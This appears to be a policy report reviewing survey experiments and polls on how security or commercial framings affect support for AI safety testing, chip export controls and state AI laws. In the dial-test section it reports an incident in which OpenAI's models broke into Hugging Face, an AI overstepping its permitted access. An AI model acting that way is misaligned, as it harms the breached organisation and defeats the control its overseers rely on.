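In the invented Senate vote, calling a testing bill a security measure won over 16 opponents and lost six supporters. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests for such a shift by giving some people a security reason and others a commercial reason for the same AI safety measure. Several experiments come close, and many polls include related questions.

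### Experiments with messages and proposals

The oldest of these survey experiments is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report from GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford University. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe first told every respondent that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles. In the first, a senior national security official urged the United States to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. In the third, Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all people.

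Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements: that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and that it should work with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. The article about staying ahead of China changed the answers very little. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The Hawking article also warned of war but had little effect, so the speaker or the wording may have mattered as much as the danger.

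The result for the first article is weaker evidence against the security rationale than it looks. People who read no article had still read about an arms race in the introduction, so those who read the article may have learned little new from it. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about military spending and cooperation, not the safety measures this report covers.

Respondents' answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of -0.05. Many did not think the country had to choose between military investment and cooperation, though those who had read the Musk article were more likely to think it did. If people think about safety rules in the same way, the race argument can work only after a speaker persuades them that the rules would make the country lose its lead.

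Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, varied the content of proposals instead of the message. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations that differed in three ways: whether they favoured innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. The researchers assigned these features at random so they could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

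People chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when its aim was safety, about four times the effect of either of the other features. The gap would have been larger if the two proposals in a pair had not often shared the same aim. When the aims differed, roughly 60 percent of people would have chosen safety. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while the preference in China was too weak to distinguish from chance. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less about safety than others, and most legislators come from that group.

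Innovation is close to the commercial rationale, but people who want safe AI may be thinking of a faulty medical system or a lost job rather than China, so wanting safety is not the same as accepting the security rationale. The experiment therefore shows what people want regulation to achieve, but not whether a security argument would make them more willing to accept a particular rule.

Other experiments suggest that messages can change opinion on related questions. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that telling Americans about AI's environmental benefits lowered their support for regulating it. In China, internet users became more willing to share personal data with private companies after researchers reminded them of the technology competition with the United States (*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness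 to share personal data in China*). The researchers thought nationalism was the likely cause. Singer's doctoral thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security* (2024), which includes an experiment on Taiwan's chip industry, concludes that people accept higher economic costs when they face an adversary in technology. Rivalry can therefore make people accept a burden, at least when it seems to help their own side.

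An experiment comparing the two rationales would not be difficult to run. Researchers could describe a mandatory AI safety test to one group as a way to protect the country from adversaries, to a second as a way to help American companies win customers, and to a third without giving a reason. If about 65 percent of people supported the test, each group would need roughly 1,400 people for a good chance of detecting a five-point difference. That is about 4,200 people in total, and most polls of AI policy interview 1,000 to 3,000.

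### Polls that put a reason in the question

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 71 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release and 59 percent supported national-security testing by the federal government. One possible reading is that mentioning national security lowers support for a testing proposal by 12 points.

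The stated reason may not explain the gap in support, because the proposals differ in other ways too. One is explicitly mandatory and takes place before release, while the other puts the federal government in charge and may sound like intelligence work. Any of these differences could account for the gap. An experiment would change only the stated reason and keep everything else the same.

Comparing the parties' answers to the same question is somewhat safer, because everybody heard the same words.

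| Measure | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |
| Formal safety review | 64% | 66% |
| National-security testing by the government | 56% | 65% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 65% | 71% |
| Controls on exports of AI to adversaries | 61% | 72% |
| Safety standards led by the government | 67% | 61% |

Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of measures that mention security, and less supportive of government-led standards. Each party made up roughly a third of the sample, so the margin of error for a gap between them is about ten points, and the nine-point gap on national-security testing could be chance. The pattern across several questions is stronger evidence than any one of them. It is consistent with a security rationale appealing to Republicans, but 72 percent of the same Republicans supported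 ordinary safety tests, so most of them did not need that rationale to support testing.

American Compass (2026), a conservative research group that wants a complete ban on advanced chip sales to China, hired YouGov to survey 1,000 Americans in early May on a direct choice between the two rationales. The pollsters explained that selling chips might let American companies lead the Chinese market, and that prohibiting sales would preserve the largest possible lead. They also offered a compromise of selling older chips. Among respondents, 58 percent chose a complete ban (67 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats), and only 9 percent wanted to sell the most advanced chips.

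The question was slightly unbalanced because the argument for a ban ended with the claim that China would never let an American company control its market anyway, which rebuts the commercial argument. Among people who wanted restrictions, fewer than a fifth chose the argument that the country is in a race and should build the biggest lead. More thought that AI was dangerous technology and that an authoritarian government should not have it.

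On 18 June, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,023 likely voters a similar question (*Export Control Toplines*, 2026). Sixty-four percent gave priority to restricting chip sales "when needed to protect U.S. national security", and 25 percent to helping American companies sell more. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers. The words "when needed" make the security option easy to accept, because even Nvidia could agree to restrictions that really were needed. The same poll asked about AI policy in general, and 67 percent gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies, against 21 percent for encouraging innovation by American companies. Both questions would have been harder if they had included how much revenue or how many jobs would be lost by choosing the security option.

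Sponsors can also affect which messages a poll tests. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that usually opposes strict technology regulation, criticises the polling firm Blue Rose Research for testing an advertisement that claimed AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. The criticism is fair, because even if a false claim persuades people, researchers don't learn how they would respond to a true one. It applies equally to polls that assume a safety rule would give China the lead.

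Voters may also find the two official rationales less attractive than reasons that governments rarely give. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed about 6,200 voters unattributed quotations from public figures. Only 35 percent agreed with David Sacks that the country must "help our companies win" by cutting red tape, while 60 percent agreed with Pope Leo that builders of AI must exercise moral judgment. In Britain, the 2026 report *UK Compass* found that even most supporters of the right-wing party Reform preferred regulation presented as restraining billionaires over a pro-business alternative.

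### Wanting to lead and wanting rules

Most Americans think U.S. leadership in AI is important, but how important they say it is depends on how the survey asks. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent rated its importance at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), only 43 percent called it extremely or very important, with 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats saying so. The results are compatible, because someone who rates leadership a 6 might well tell Pew that it is "somewhat" important.

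RAND also examined why people want the United States to lead in AI. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important, but they were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND inferred that many people want the country to seize the technology's opportunities, and that worry about China comes from the wider rivalry. This would fit the commercial rationale better than the security one. But people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways, such as income or working in technology, and the analysis adjusted only for sex, education and age.

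When polls ask people to choose between AI safety rules and faster development, most usually choose the rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development. In the same survey, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most voters chose stricter rules even when told that China might take the lead. Trump voters were more divided. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), those who identify with the MAGA movement split 42 to 42 percent between making AI safe and developing it quickly to beat China, while 54 percent of other Trump voters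 chose safety.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Who ran or sponsored it | Cost of safety rules named in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | RAND | None |
| Vigers and Lall | 2025 | National sample of adults | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Slower development |
| Swartz | April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Change Research | Possible loss of the lead to China |
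| Politico | May 2026 | Voters, grouped by 2024 vote | Politico | Faster development in China |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Pew | None |

The Gallup result is somewhat more credible because Gallup's partner on the poll, founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, wants the United States to stay ahead in AI and had no obvious reason to want a result that favoured rules.

Mentioning China may lower Republicans' support for AI safety. In Gallup's survey, 79 percent of Republicans preferred to keep safety rules even if that slowed development. When Politico's survey instead presented faster development in China as the downside, 42 percent of MAGA voters and 54 percent of Trump's other voters supported safety. Part of the drop probably comes from other differences, since Gallup asked about keeping rules and Politico about priorities, and a year of debate about AI passed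 between the surveys. Still, the comparison is one of the few signs that the race argument changes the answers of the voters it mainly appeals to.

These polls may also overstate how firmly people hold their views. Someone who has never thought about the trade-off can choose safety in a survey without giving anything up, but might change sides after an advertising campaign about China or after losing a job to a foreign competitor.

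### A real incident and executives' warnings

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. The first round's script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

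In the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Conservatives who had dismissed catastrophe as speculation now took it seriously and grudgingly accepted regulation. They still preferred specific measures, such as a duty to report incidents, to "more regulation" in general.

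Focus groups are small, and the firm published no figures for the change. The firm also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped an argument that had worked badly, so the incident was not the only difference between the rounds. Still, the result fits the rival explanation better than a theory based on stated reasons, because describing what a model had done worked where an appeal to authority had failed.

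The groups had already supported six specific measures in the first round, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the incident mainly made the danger believable. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. Such an agreement would address the concern about China without dropping the American rules, and neither official rationale includes one.

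### Legislators and other officials

Public opinion affects policy only through people with the authority to act, and researchers know much less about those people than about the public. The best experiment on legislators is in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff invited about 7,300 state legislators to a webinar on AI, randomly sending each legislator one of six emails. Some emails focused on AI's economic and geopolitical effects, with stories such as the growing competition with China. Others focused on its social and ethical effects, with stories such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error.

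Legislators who were emailed a story were 30 percent more likely to click on a link or to register for or attend the webinar than those who were emailed only basic information about the organisation. The economic and geopolitical emails did no better than the ethical ones among legislators of either party. This counts against the view that politicians pay attention to AI only when someone mentions China or growth.

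However, clicks are weak evidence of how legislators would vote, since a legislator might open a story about China out of curiosity and then oppose the bill it was meant to support. The emails also combined economic and geopolitical arguments, so the experiment could not show whether security or commerce worked better. Schiff and Schiff ran it a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few legislators had settled views on AI.

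Those views have since become more partisan. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022. Neither party was closely identified with AI at first, so a bill's supporters could attach it to whichever policy field had the most favourable politics, which Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. Cooperation became harder as legislators linked AI to subjects that already divided the parties, lobbyists became better organised, and proposals moved from studying AI to restricting it.

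On this account, the security rationale helps a measure by moving it into a policy area where the parties still agree, such as China. The benefit would disappear if that area also became partisan. There are early signs of a partisan split over AI companies. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher two years later.

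Opinion can move quickly without a new official reason. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked elected county, city and township officials whether the government should regulate AI. Support rose from 56 percent in spring 2022 to 74 percent in spring 2023, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and Biden did not issue his main AI order until October 2023. The launch and its publicity are therefore more likely causes than a strategy document, though Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other influences.

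Evidence from legislatures is thinner still. In the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57 percent of congressional staff wanted a mix of federal and state rules. A March 2026 poll of 40 Ohio legislators suggested they were still undecided about how to regulate AI and who should do it (Axios, *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, 2026). Neither poll varied the reason for regulating.

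### Why popular measures have not become law

If public support were enough, Congress would probably have required tests already. In an early 2026 University of Pennsylvania survey, 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*). One obstacle is that voters may support a measure without caring much about it. Suppose that of every 100 voters, 71 support mandatory testing and 13 oppose it, as in the institute's poll. If 5 percent of the supporters and 30 percent of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a senator who backs testing gains about 3.6 votes and loses about 3.9. The 30 percent is invented, but industry-funded campaigns can raise the actual share, and groups on both sides spent millions of dollars before the 2026 elections.

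Supporters of rules also disagree about what the rules should be. Gallup found that 54 percent wanted the government to write them and 53 percent wanted companies to write a shared set together, so some evidently wanted both. More people trusted independent experts to test models (72 percent) than trusted the government to do it (48 percent). Trump could therefore present the White House Accord, with its outside auditors, as close to what the public wanted, although the companies choose the auditors.

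In the most promising bargain in Congress, companies would accept rules in return for one federal standard that replaces many state laws. Many voters want the rules without the override, and only 16 percent told the institute that they would bar states from regulating AI. Toscano and Stone randomly varied the party and position of an imaginary candidate, and found that Republican candidates in strongly Republican states lost support if they favoured overriding state laws. Their publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned against such an override, and people often misjudge how they would vote. But the finding fits events in the Senate, where the Republican Marsha Blackburn helped to defeat a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

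Party strategy has caused further delay. According to Politico, many Democrats preferred to wait until after the November 2026 election to advance a bill, and considered the proposed federal safeguards weaker than existing state ones. The White House opposed an AI safety bill that a Republican had introduced in Utah. Even so, Fortune reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI while Congress stalled. State laws do not require agreement between the national parties, so public support can more easily lead to legislation there.

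Majorities of the public already support testing whether or not the question mentions national security, so a better stated reason would persuade few more people. The reason could matter more to a few undecided Republican senators, or to the president. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, told Transformer that there is a saying in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

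The fate of the bills partly supports her view. In the June polls, between 60 and 66 percent of voters backed the three chip bills, compared with 71 percent for mandatory testing. By December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the chip bills into the annual defence bill, while no testing bill had come close to passing. Popularity cannot explain the difference, because more voters backed testing. Legislators may have found the security argument more persuasive for chips, since the chip bills restrict China directly. They may also have found it easier to restrict sales to a foreign country than to impose requirements on several of the richest American companies.
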